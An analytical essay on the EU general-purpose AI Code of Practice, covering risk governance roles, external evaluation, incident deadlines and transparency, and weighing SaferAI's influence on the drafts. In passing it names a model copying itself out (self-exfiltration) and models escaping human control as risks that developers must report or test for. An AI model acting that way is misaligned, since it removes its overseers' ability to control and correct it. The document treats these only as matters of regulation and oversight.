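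Murray's concern is more plausible for a series of small steps. If model B qualifies by comparison with model A, and model C by comparison with model B, each step might be harmless, but together they could produce a real increase in risk, as with the marginal risk assessments that worry SaferAI. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment. The text doesn't make clear whether an assessment shortened under this clause counts, but if it does, such a chain is possible.

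### Models used only inside a company

Papadatos has argued that the Code does not cover models used only inside a company. This is largely right for a model that the company never puts on the market, but too broad for internal use in general.

The second draft explicitly required an assessment before a company deployed a model "internally or externally". In the third draft, the chairs wrote that companies did not have to notify the AI Office of models they would not place on the EU market. They asked companies only to consider doing so if they made significant internal use of such a model, or used it solely to develop another model for the market. The final chapter contains neither the second draft's rule nor this request.

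It does contain other rules that apply before release. Companies must run quick tests throughout development, protect unreleased models from theft, and proceed with the "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable. The glossary's definition of use includes the company's own use. A developer whose staff use a model for three months before launch therefore has duties during those months.

But the full assessment and the Model Report are due only before or at the time of release. If a company used a powerful model for its own research and never released it, those deadlines would never apply. It is also doubtful whether the remaining rules would bind the company for that model, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the market. SaferAI's framework would have covered this case because it calls for testing during training.

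### The dispute over the compulsory list

The first draft listed six risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. Four were versions of the four in the final code, and the other two were large-scale illegal discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The second draft made automated research part of a risk called loss of human oversight. Discrimination was still on the list in December 2024 but is not in the final one.

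Rights groups objected to the narrowing. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT complained that the draft made privacy an optional risk and dropped environmental risks. It argued that the chairs were wrong to limit the Code to risks arising only from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act refers to international approaches that recognise bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks.

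The chairs' reading also has support in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination and leaks of personal data arguably don't fit that definition, because less advanced models can cause them too. In the second draft, the chairs had also given weight to whether a developer could meaningfully assess a risk itself. A developer can test a model for bias, but whether the model shuts thousands of people out of jobs depends partly on which employers use it and how.

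CDT got a little of what it wanted in the final text, which includes discrimination, privacy and the environment among the examples that companies must draw on when they compile their own list of risks. A company may still conclude that none of them is a systemic risk from its model. SaferAI's rule on omissions would have helped here, although SaferAI works mainly on other risks.

### Objections to the burden

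Industry complained that the rules required too much work and went beyond the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The chairs' notes show where complaints about workload led to changes, though they rarely identify who complained. Some respondents to the first draft said it was onerous to require companies to give the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions. They also warned that legal departments might demand strict approval before staff could research risks at all. The chairs removed the requirement. In the third draft, they narrowed the duty to forecast when a model would reach each tier, because participants said capabilities were easier to predict than outcomes such as widespread economic damage.

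The Ada Lovelace Institute called the third draft "highly targeted". It cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the rules on systemic risk would cover only about 25 models, and noted that the one European developer affected had described the Act as workable. The number of models is a poor measure of the work required for each, but it does mean that most of the cost falls on a few large companies. Smaller signatories may also put less detail in their Model Reports.

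The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is weak when applied to the rules on estimating risk, since Article 56 refers to the severity and probability of systemic risks. It is stronger when applied to the rule on stopping development. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from development, but it doesn't mention stopping it. The chairs could reply that stopping is the only mitigation left when no available safeguard is good enough.

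## Proposals on company governance and outside scrutiny, traced through the drafts

SaferAI's framework also divides duties within a company so that someone with no stake in a release can object to it, and it has outsiders check the work. The final Code covers all these proposals, though often in a weaker form than SaferAI wanted.

The code would probably have included some rule on governance regardless of who took part in the drafting. Recital 114 of the AI Act, which the first draft quoted, lists "accountability and governance processes" among the ways a provider can manage systemic risk.

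| Proposal | What SaferAI's framework asks for | Final Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | A senior manager personally responsible for each risk | Someone must be responsible for managing the risks | Taken up, with the post left open |
| Board-level oversight | Oversight by the board or a comparable separate body | Oversight by the board or "another suitable independent body" | Taken up |
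| Central risk function | A risk executive who owns no risks, with a supporting team | Someone must support and monitor risk management, but their independence is optional | Weakened |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board's audit committee | The board must receive assurance, but from internal auditors only "if available" | Weakened |
| Safety culture | Staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment | A duty to promote a "healthy risk culture", illustrated by examples | Weakened |
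| Whistleblowing | Anonymous channels | Reporting channels and non-retaliation, as examples of a healthy culture | Weakened |
| External evaluation | Outside testers with enough time and access, whose findings the company doesn't suppress | Compulsory before release, with two exceptions | Taken up |
| Public disclosure | Publication of the company's risks and how it governs them | A public summary where "necessary" | Weakened |
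| Incident reporting | | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | None, because Article 55 already required reporting |

### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 deals with who manages risk inside a company. Under its first part, Measure 8.1, each signatory must clearly define four responsibilities:

- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents;
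- support and monitoring of the risk management process;
- assurance, which means giving the board or another independent body grounds to believe that the process is adequate.

The company then divides these responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors, in a way that suits its size and structure. It must describe this division in its Safety and Security Framework, which it sends to the AI Office.

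Samwald and colleagues also included a ready-made arrangement. A company that adopts all of it, as far as is appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met Measure 8.1. A board committee or independent body oversees the process. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks and delegate parts of this work to managers below them. Another executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors the process. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance, supported by an audit function "or equivalent".

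This is the three lines of defence model that SaferAI had recommended. Suppose a large developer has the four posts below, and its new model turns out to be much better than the last at finding flaws in software.

| Post | Responsibility | Line of defence | Part in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Ownership | First | Has a filter built for dangerous requests and proposes the release |
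| Chief risk officer | Support and monitoring | Second | Assesses the risk separately and challenges the proposal |
| Head of internal audit | Assurance | Third | Checks whether both followed the company's framework and reports to the board |
| Board risk committee | Oversight | Above the three lines | Questions all three |

The head of research wants to release the model and may sincerely believe that the filter is good enough. The chief risk officer has no launch date to meet, so can more easily point out that the testers got past the filter twice. If the two become too friendly over the years, the auditor may notice that the risk officer has stopped challenging the head of research.

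The separation between the first two posts is the most useful feature of the example, but it is part of the ready-made arrangement, which Measure 8.1 doesn't require. A company could make its head of product responsible for monitoring risk and argue that this suited its structure, but it would lose the presumption and have to persuade the AI Office. The central risk function therefore counts as weakened. Ownership counts as taken up because every signatory must make someone responsible for managing the risks, even though the Code doesn't require a named owner for each risk.

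The Code also does not specify who makes the final decision, which SaferAI wanted a committee of senior managers to make. Neither the chief risk officer nor the auditor has a veto under the Code, and the company only has to describe in its Model Report how it decided to go ahead.

Campos said in his August 2025 talk that this part of the Code surprised him most, because it was the biggest change from what companies were doing. He described it as requiring an executive for each risk, which is stricter than the Code's wording. He also compared the oversight committee to OpenAI's safety advisory group, but that group advises management, so a board committee would be a closer match.

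The proposals are lighter for smaller companies, since a start-up with 40 employees would struggle to fill all four posts with different people. A single board member can take on most of the oversight, and the board itself can review the process, for instance when it approves the yearly assessment of the framework.

### The Commission's reading of Commitment 8

Phrases such as "as suitable" leave a company unsure how much it has to do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October, tries to settle how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first. The official catalogue lists DG CONNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office, as the author. It names no individuals, so it is unclear whether officials or outside researchers wrote the report.

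The report covers all three measures in Commitment 8 but focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, based on the plain meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a duty should not go further than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should have some practical effect).

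These methods can give different answers, as with the words "if available", which Samwald and colleagues put beside internal auditors. Read plainly, the words don't require a company without an audit function to create one. But the surrounding text makes internal assurance one of the four compulsory responsibilities and adds external assurance only "as appropriate", so someone inside the company must do the job, whatever their title. The purpose of the rule suggests that this person should not be checking their own work, since the board would learn little from that. Proportionality is a reason to ask less of a small company, but a large developer that relied on "if available" to avoid any independent check would have a poor argument. On this reading, the Code comes close to what SaferAI wanted.

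The European Commission also relates the three measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then uses the legal analysis and this comparison to set priorities for each measure and to draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. This gives some support to SaferAI's general view that such practices can carry over to AI, although it doesn't show where the chairs got them.

A checklist is useful here because Measure 8.1 describes responsibilities but not the evidence that someone is carrying them out. Two companies could publish the same organisation chart even if only one let its chief risk officer see test results before a launch. A report of this kind probably does not formally count as AI Office guidance that signatories must follow when interpreting the Code, but a company that departed from it would be wise to write down why.

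### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the board and senior management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a risk responsibility, so that they have the means to do their jobs. Computing power is an unusual item in a governance rule, but safety teams need it to test models. Thorough tests of a large model use the same scarce chips that researchers want for training the next one, so a safety team with a generous salary budget can still end up with too few test runs. The Code sets no minimum for any of the four resources and requires only that they be "appropriate" for the model's systemic risks.

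Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that the people responsible for risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Samwald and colleagues give seven signs of such a culture. The first five are that leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and staff use internal reporting channels and see results. The last two concern whistleblowers.

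An inspector could easily check some of these, for example by asking for the survey results or for the number of reports staff filed last year and what happened to each. But the seven items are examples of indicators, joined by "and/or", so a company can lack one of them without breaking the Code. Campos said the wording on culture had ended up "much weaker than the initial text" and that he found it hard to see how anyone would enforce it. SaferAI's "just culture" would have given staff a more definite assurance.

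### What happened to the whistleblower clause

Campos called the loss of whistleblower protection one of the Code's biggest failures. He said the protection was in all three drafts but not in the final text. He thought one of the biggest companies had probably pushed for its removal, but added "I guess" and "I'm not sure". Later in the same talk, he said the clause was missing "evidently" because the EU has separate legislation on whistleblowers. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that disliked the clause could have cited the existing law, but neither is evidence of the chairs' reasoning.

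Part of the whistleblower proposal survives in Measure 8.3. The sixth indicator is that a company tells its workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find. The seventh is that it does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about a model's systemic risks, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad appraisals and a hostile workplace. This description is broad, but it lacks force because it only illustrates what a healthy culture looks like. The proposal therefore counts as weakened rather than left out.

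The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive separately protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to infringements of the Act. An engineer who reports that an employer has hidden a serious incident may therefore have legal protection whether or not the employer signed the Code. Samwald and colleagues state in the recitals that Measure 8.3 does not affect a company's obligations under the directive.

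Even so, the directive leaves gaps that a firm clause in the Code could have narrowed. The directive is about breaches of law, but an engineer may believe that a model is dangerous even though the company has followed every rule. The seventh indicator covers this engineer because it refers to information about systemic risks. Many of the people who train and test the leading models work in the United States, and it is far from certain that a European country's whistleblower law would help them against an American employer. A commitment by the company itself could have applied to all its staff. Campos hoped that other jurisdictions would fill the gap.

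### When a company needs an outside evaluator

The drafts are much firmer on outside evaluators. The first draft's rule on model evaluations allowed evaluators to be "internal or external", as long as they were qualified for the risk in question. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* referred to external evaluators "where appropriate". It also required companies to include in the Model Report any reports from outside assessors who had reviewed the model before deployment, and to describe whether and how outside assessments had informed the decision to release the model.

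The final text keeps both reporting duties and makes outside evaluation the default. As part of the full assessment before release, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own testers. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to that risk.
- The company has looked for a qualified evaluator early on and failed to appoint one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

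A company that uses either exception must justify this in its Model Report. The quick tests during development don't require outsiders at all.

A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. Samwald and colleagues also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A call followed by an evaluation would therefore take about eight weeks, so a company that starts looking two weeks before launch can't easily claim the second exception.

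That exception could still become a problem. Few organisations can test whether a model might escape human control, and the company itself judges whether a candidate is "adequately qualified", with some incentive to reject candidates. The company is supposed to count the extra uncertainty against release, but the Code doesn't specify how much, so it could add a small safety margin and go ahead. The AI Office can at least read the justification and compare it with those of other companies that did find someone.

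An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. Financial independence is difficult in practice because someone has to pay for weeks of expert work. An evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting a strict reading of this condition.

Campos said evaluators had been in a weak position because a developer could stop working with any who were too negative, so they asked for little and criticised cautiously. He expected the Code to reduce this problem but not solve it, which seems right. Under the Code, evaluators control the publication of their findings, and the company may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI later rated had promised evaluators this kind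 of freedom. But a company may still choose its evaluators, and what it passes on to the AI Office must respect existing confidentiality agreements. Much therefore depends on the contract the two sides sign before testing starts.

Outside scrutiny continues after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with both versions' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) where these exist. Evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards because, if a model refuses their requests, they can test its safeguards but not what it could do for someone who bypassed them.

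These evaluators also have protection that the company's own staff lack, since the code mentions not retaliating against staff only as an example of good culture. A signatory "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, if they meet certain conditions, such as not misusing user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would increase the risk.

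### Objections to outside testing

The second draft expected providers to give external evaluators ample time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Providers argued that this went far beyond existing norms, under which developers admitted a few selected assessors on strict security and confidentiality terms. They wanted the Code to recognise other approaches after a model's release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

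The security concern is reasonable, because criminals would want a version of a model without safeguards and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Samwald and colleagues addressed it by requiring evaluators to have their own information security procedures and to agree to protect commercial secrets. Companies must also consider the security risks of deeper access and take measures against them. After release, they can set stricter selection criteria for the unprotected version than for the public one.

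The final text concedes less on bug bounties. It lists them among the examples of monitoring after release, and they do not replace an evaluation before release. This is sensible because if a company lets people download a model's weights and a tester then finds that the model can help make a pathogen, the company can't take the copies back. Even if the model stays on the company's servers, a discovery after launch may come after people have already been harmed.

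Industry's appeal to norms was the weakest part of its case, because companies had largely set those norms themselves by deciding which outsiders to admit and for how long. A code that only recorded them would have changed nothing. Cost is a better objection for smaller developers, who may ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### Serious incidents

The Code sets deadlines for Article 55's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay." They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

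| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

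The reporting deadline starts to run as soon as the company reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company adds to the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, with an analysis of the causes, including the inputs that produced the harmful output and any safeguards that failed.

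If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the developer may not know for weeks that they used its model, and no deadline applies until it finds out. Companies must therefore actively look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, and tell users and other companies how to report them.

Campos supported incident reporting with an example from aviation, where engineers had concentrated on mechanical failures until accident reports showed that human error caused most crashes. They then redesigned procedures around how people behave under stress. He also recalled that companies had set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities after making voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, but when someone tested the addresses, almost none of the companies fixed the problems. He therefore valued the duty to explain the response as well as the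 incident.

The aviation industry also learns from near misses, but the Code requires less on these. A company doesn't have to file a separate report on a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It must consider the near miss when it reviews its framework and Model Report, and must include patterns of near misses in the report on a related serious incident. The AI Office might therefore learn about a series of near misses only after a related serious incident has happened.

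The scope of "serious incident" is another weak point. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concluded that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents might not be. The Code can't fully solve this because the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

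Nearly all of this information goes to the AI Office. The public is entitled to a small part of it.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | Unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise | A summary, where necessary |
| Test results | All that are relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples from each relevant test | A high-level description in the summary |
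| External evaluators' reports | As part of the Model Report, subject to confidentiality | If the evaluators publish them |
| Incident reports | Within the deadlines above | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards | On request | No duty to publish |

Campos liked the rule on random samples. Five examples of what a model was asked and how it answered give away few trade secrets, but they can reveal a badly designed test. When a listener asked how anyone would know the samples were random, he admitted that a company could cheat, though he thought large companies broke the law less often than people expect. The AI Office can also ask for many more samples afterwards, which makes cherry-picking harder to sustain.

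The requirement to publish became weaker during the drafting. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* assumed that there would be a public version of the Model Report, from which a company could remove some information, such as commercial information so sensitive that publishing it would do harm out of proportion to "any societal benefit". In the final text, the public version is only a summary, and a company must publish it only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the public's interest in it. No summary is necessary for a model that counts as similarly safe under this rule.

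Several members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss and Michael McNamara, alleged that the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Their complaint is consistent with the difference between the two texts, but it doesn't identify who asked for the removals.

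The Code also sets no deadline for the public summary. Campos criticised Google and OpenAI for releasing models well before the documents describing their safety tests, and hoped that such delays would become rarer. They should become rarer for the AI Office, because companies must send it the Model Report by the time they release a model. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it provides an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. People outside government could still wait much longer for the summary.

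There are arguments for keeping some of this confidential. A full public account of a model's safeguards would help people who want to defeat them. Publication could also make companies less candid. Campos thought that companies kept their internal risk estimates private for fear of bad publicity. A company that had to publish a 3% chance of a disaster might avoid reaching that estimate. A confidential report to a regulator reduces that pressure.

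But confidentiality makes outside scrutiny depend on one regulator with limited staff. SaferAI had wanted more disclosure, and after the Code came out, Campos said that other jurisdictions, including the United States, could be more ambitious about public transparency and more specific about what companies must share. He doubted that the public summaries would contain risk estimates. Without those estimates, an outside expert can see that a company considers its model safe enough but can't dispute the reasoning.

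Even the AI Office may find the reports hard to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers had considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. Methods, baselines and formats differ, so the results are hard to compare. The office also has limited insight into how companies escalate and respond to worrying findings, which Commitment 8 is supposed to organise.

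Safety depends not only on measurements but also on decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without requiring companies to make them in a particular way. The Code partly achieves this for the regulator. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and produce both if the AI Office asks. However, the office has to know what to ask for, and nobody else can request this information.

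## How much of the result can be credited to SaferAI

Most of what SaferAI wanted is in the final Code in some form, and its staff commented on the drafts. SaferAI may have persuaded the chairs, or the chairs may have taken the same ideas from older standards and company policies that SaferAI had also drawn on.

### What SaferAI's staff claim

Malcolm Murray makes the largest claim, that the Code adheres closely to SaferAI's framework and shows the influence of independent experts such as himself. Campos has said that the Code "largely improved upon" the framework. Henry Papadatos, in his AI Frontiers article, claimed only to have contributed feedback.

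None of the three names a clause that came from SaferAI. Murray says the Code adheres to the framework, but like Campos he is describing a resemblance, which readers can check. His remark about fingerprints is a claim of influence, but he shares the credit among a group of experts.

All three men had an interest in the Code's success. Campos told his audience that new research on risk modelling and risk estimation could quickly change what companies have to do under the Code, and that SaferAI was working on both. A nonprofit that depends on grants and contracts also benefits if people believe it shaped an important set of rules. Despite these incentives, SaferAI's staff claim fairly little, which makes their statements easier to believe.

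Campos also offered a good alternative explanation for the resemblance. He said the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries deal with very different hazards but have converged on the same general steps for managing them, and that the Code builds on those steps. He said most industries with serious risks already do what its rules on internal responsibilities describe. He named METR and RAND as examples of the leading organisations involved in the drafting.

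### What the drafters say about their sources

The chairs and vice-chairs have described their sources only in general terms. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed only broad categories of influences, such as the literature on AI governance and earlier EU codes of practice. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added industry best practice and the expertise of providers.

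The drafters of the safety chapter issued a joint statement with the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They thanked no one by name and wrote that the chapter incorporated feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts". They also endorsed an outside proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, attributing it only to "a group of AI experts".

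The drafters' notes on changes between drafts likewise credit "stakeholder feedback" or "some respondents". *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, also includes an explainer and two FAQs that the drafters wrote to answer stakeholders' questions. No known draft, explainer, official paper or interview with a drafter credits SaferAI with a measure.

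The drafters cited the Institute of Internal Auditors and the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 in the second draft, and the final text refers to RAND's report on protecting model weights. If they had adopted SaferAI's system of paired risk and control indicators, they might have cited its framework too. But they had less reason to cite a participant's comments, which the Commission had promised to keep confidential, so the lack of a citation is only weak evidence against SaferAI's influence.

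At least one drafter later worked closely with SaferAI. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, was the lead author of the 2026 paper on open problems in risk management that Papadatos and James Gealy co-wrote. This suggests that she valued their expertise, but the collaboration became public after the Code was finished and does not show whose ideas she used while drafting it.

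### Where else the ideas could have come from

The Code's basic sequence is older than SaferAI. ISO 31000, published in 2009 and last revised in 2018, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, and follows it with risk treatment. The Code's second draft had one commitment for each of the three stages of assessment, under the same names, and the chairs said their main goal for these commitments was to "align closely with existing standards in risk management".

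SaferAI had used the same standards. Campos had compared company policies with ISO 31000 in 2023, and the framework paper by Campos and colleagues relies on a 2005 review that found five steps common to most industries. They also treated governance as a separate component, following the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the American standards institute, published in January 2023. The AI Office had made governance a separate heading in its July 2024 consultation, more than six months before SaferAI published its own governance proposals.

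For company governance, Campos and colleagues credit the practice of naming risk owners to 2017 guidance from COSO, an American group of accounting and auditing bodies. The Institute of Internal Auditors issued the current version of its three lines model in 2020, and Schuett applied the model to AI companies in his 2023 paper.

Thresholds have a similar history. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The first draft's phrase "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" is much closer to the Seoul text than to SaferAI's "risk tolerance".

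One of the drafters had also written about thresholds. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a vice-chair of the governance group, published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in June 2024 with his colleagues Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. SaferAI's framework connects risk and capability in much the same way. The final Code's emphasis on capability tiers matches the GovAI paper well, and the drafters did not need SaferAI to learn about this approach.

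### Three tests of influence

The three tests of whether a measure came from SaferAI are timing, wording and testimony. They differ greatly in strength, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that SaferAI was the source of a measure. If it was the source, it certainly proposed the measure first. But if the idea was already common, there might be an 80% chance that SaferAI would have proposed it before the draft anyway. Learning that the timing fits then raises the reader's belief only to

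0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

An unusual phrase would be far more informative. Suppose drafters who borrow from SaferAI keep its wording 30% of the time, while drafters who don't would arrive at the same phrase 1% of the time. Finding the phrase would raise the original 20% to

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 88%.

If the phrase is missing, the belief falls only to about 15%, because drafters often reword what they borrow.

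### Risk modelling

Risk modelling is a good candidate for SaferAI's influence because the final rule is close to what SaferAI wanted and became stricter during the drafting. The timing also fits, since SaferAI had published its ideas on risk modelling about a month before the first draft, in which the chairs asked companies to identify the "pathways" to each risk. However, in 2023 Koessler and Schuett had already reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries that AI companies could use, so SaferAI was not the only possible source.

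The Code's wording on risk modelling is not evidence of SaferAI's influence. The Code defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. Campos and colleagues similarly describe "step-by-step scenarios of risk pathways", but they published this in February 2025, after the chairs had used "pathways" in two drafts. In the second draft, the chairs also called the method "threat modelling", a term from computer security.

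The final measure on risk modelling does not mention event trees, fault trees, surveys of experts, or a probability for each step that helps determine how strong the safeguards must be. These features are more distinctive of SaferAI's approach.

Risk modelling went from optional to compulsory between March and July 2025, and this is the change that most needs explaining. SaferAI had publicly called for it in February, so the timing is again consistent with SaferAI's influence. But the chairs gave no public reason for the change. They also reorganised this part of the text, with one measure for developing scenarios and another for modelling the risk, and may have made modelling compulsory just to complete the sequence.

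Nobody involved has said that SaferAI was responsible. Papadatos praised the rule on risk modelling as a major advance in the same article in which he disclosed his feedback, but he did not link the rule to that feedback. SaferAI may therefore have influenced this measure, but there is little evidence that it did.

### A close match in wording

The closest match in wording concerns numerical estimates. Campos and colleagues suggested that a company might limit itself to "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". A month later, in the third draft published by the European Commission, the chairs gave this example of a risk estimate: "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses". They said they had added examples in response to stakeholder feedback.

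The match looks less impressive in context. Both phrases combine a probability with an amount of damage, and the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Anderljung and his GovAI colleagues had used a similar example in June 2024, also with the letters X and Y, about the likelihood that cybercriminals would cause a certain amount of economic damage with an AI system's help. The GovAI example, like SaferAI's, was a limit on risk, whereas the chairs' example was only an estimate, which a company can give without saying how much risk it would accept.

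Written comments on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025, before SaferAI's paper came out. SaferAI may have used a similar formula in its comments, a drafter may have read the paper in February, or a drafter may have chosen an obvious example without help. The public record is consistent with all three possibilities.

### Risk ownership and internal audit

The order of publication counts against crediting SaferAI for the code's use of risk ownership. The first draft included a measure titled "Systemic risk ownership" almost three months before SaferAI published its governance proposals. SaferAI could have suggested the idea in the consultation that closed in September 2024, but there is no evidence that it did. The term is also common in risk management, as SaferAI's own reference to COSO shows.

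Internal audit and the chief risk officer are more promising candidates for SaferAI's influence. In the first draft, the chairs asked only for responsibility at executive and board level, with a risk committee as an example. They asked participants whether there should be "more, or other, examples" of how to comply. Five weeks later, the second draft added indicators for larger companies: a chief risk officer with a well-staffed risk function, and internal auditors who report directly to the board members overseeing risk. The chairs explained that they had added indicators and voluntary measures to address "stakeholder suggestions for robust oversight measures", including internal audit and a healthy risk culture.

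Murray worked on risk governance in the drafting process and had long experience with the subject, so he was well placed to answer the chairs' question. If SaferAI influenced the text, this is one of the most likely places. But the chairs cited the Institute of Internal Auditors as the source of the model, and Anderljung could have learned about its use for AI companies from Schuett, his colleague at GovAI. Other participants with a background in finance or auditing could also have suggested the same two posts.

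SaferAI's paper recommends the same posts, but it came out seven weeks after the second draft. Campos and colleagues may have developed these ideas earlier, or the draft may have influenced them. The same uncertainty applies to the phrase "tone at the top," which the paper uses for the example that senior leaders set. The chairs had written of "setting the tone from the top" in December, but auditors had used the expression for years, so neither side needed to borrow it from the other.

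| Proposal | Did SaferAI publish it before the relevant draft? | Is the wording distinctive? | Has a drafter credited SaferAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Yes, by about a month | No | No |
| Example combining a percentage with a sum of money | Yes, by a month | No, GovAI had used a similar one | No |
| Risk ownership | No, almost three months later | No, COSO had used the term | No |
| Chief risk officer and internal audit | No, seven weeks later | No, the chairs cited the auditors' institute | No, only unnamed stakeholders |

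### How SaferAI could have mattered without leaving a trace

These tests are better at detecting new proposals than successful defences of existing ones. Suppose companies asked the chairs to delete a measure from the first draft, and SaferAI's comments helped persuade the chairs to keep it. SaferAI would have made a difference to the code, but the measure would fail the timing test because it was in the draft before SaferAI commented, and its wording would be the chairs' own.

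Outside assessment was one measure that needed defending. The chairs reported that some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter rules on it and others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers said there were still too few established assessors and feared the measure would amount to requiring approval before release. In response, the chairs limited compulsory outside assessment to certain cases in the second draft, but the final text made it the default.

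SaferAI's framework calls for outside testers, so SaferAI probably supported a strong rule on outside testing. A knowledgeable supporter can help a chair who already favours a measure answer detailed objections. The April 2025 study of industry practice could have helped in the same way.

SaferAI's expertise may have given it more influence than its share of the responses suggests. Campos argued that few people understand the most advanced AI models, and even fewer understand how to manage their risks. The chairs had hundreds of responses to work through in a few weeks, so they would have found a precise suggestion from an experienced risk manager easier to use than a general complaint. Other specialists, including those at METR and RAND, could also have made precise suggestions.

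SaferAI can also influence how companies carry out the Code. Because the Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, Campos expected that if researchers developed a better one, the AI Office might ask companies to use it within eight to twelve months. SaferAI could therefore have more effect through later research than it had through its comments on the drafts.

### Would the Code have been the same without SaferAI?

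The AI Act and the AI Office's division of the work had settled much of the Code's general shape before any participant commented on a draft. The drafters included people who had worked on risk thresholds, AI testing and government AI safety institutes. They could have written most of the chapter from their own knowledge and the existing standards.

Other participants could also have supplied many of SaferAI's suggestions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten other participants each had a 20% chance of proposing internal auditors, and that they decided independently. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is

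1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

For a more specialised proposal, such as deriving a standard for safeguards from a numerical risk tolerance, there might be only two others who could have raised it, each with a 5% chance of doing so. The probability that at least one of them would have raised it is then 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%.

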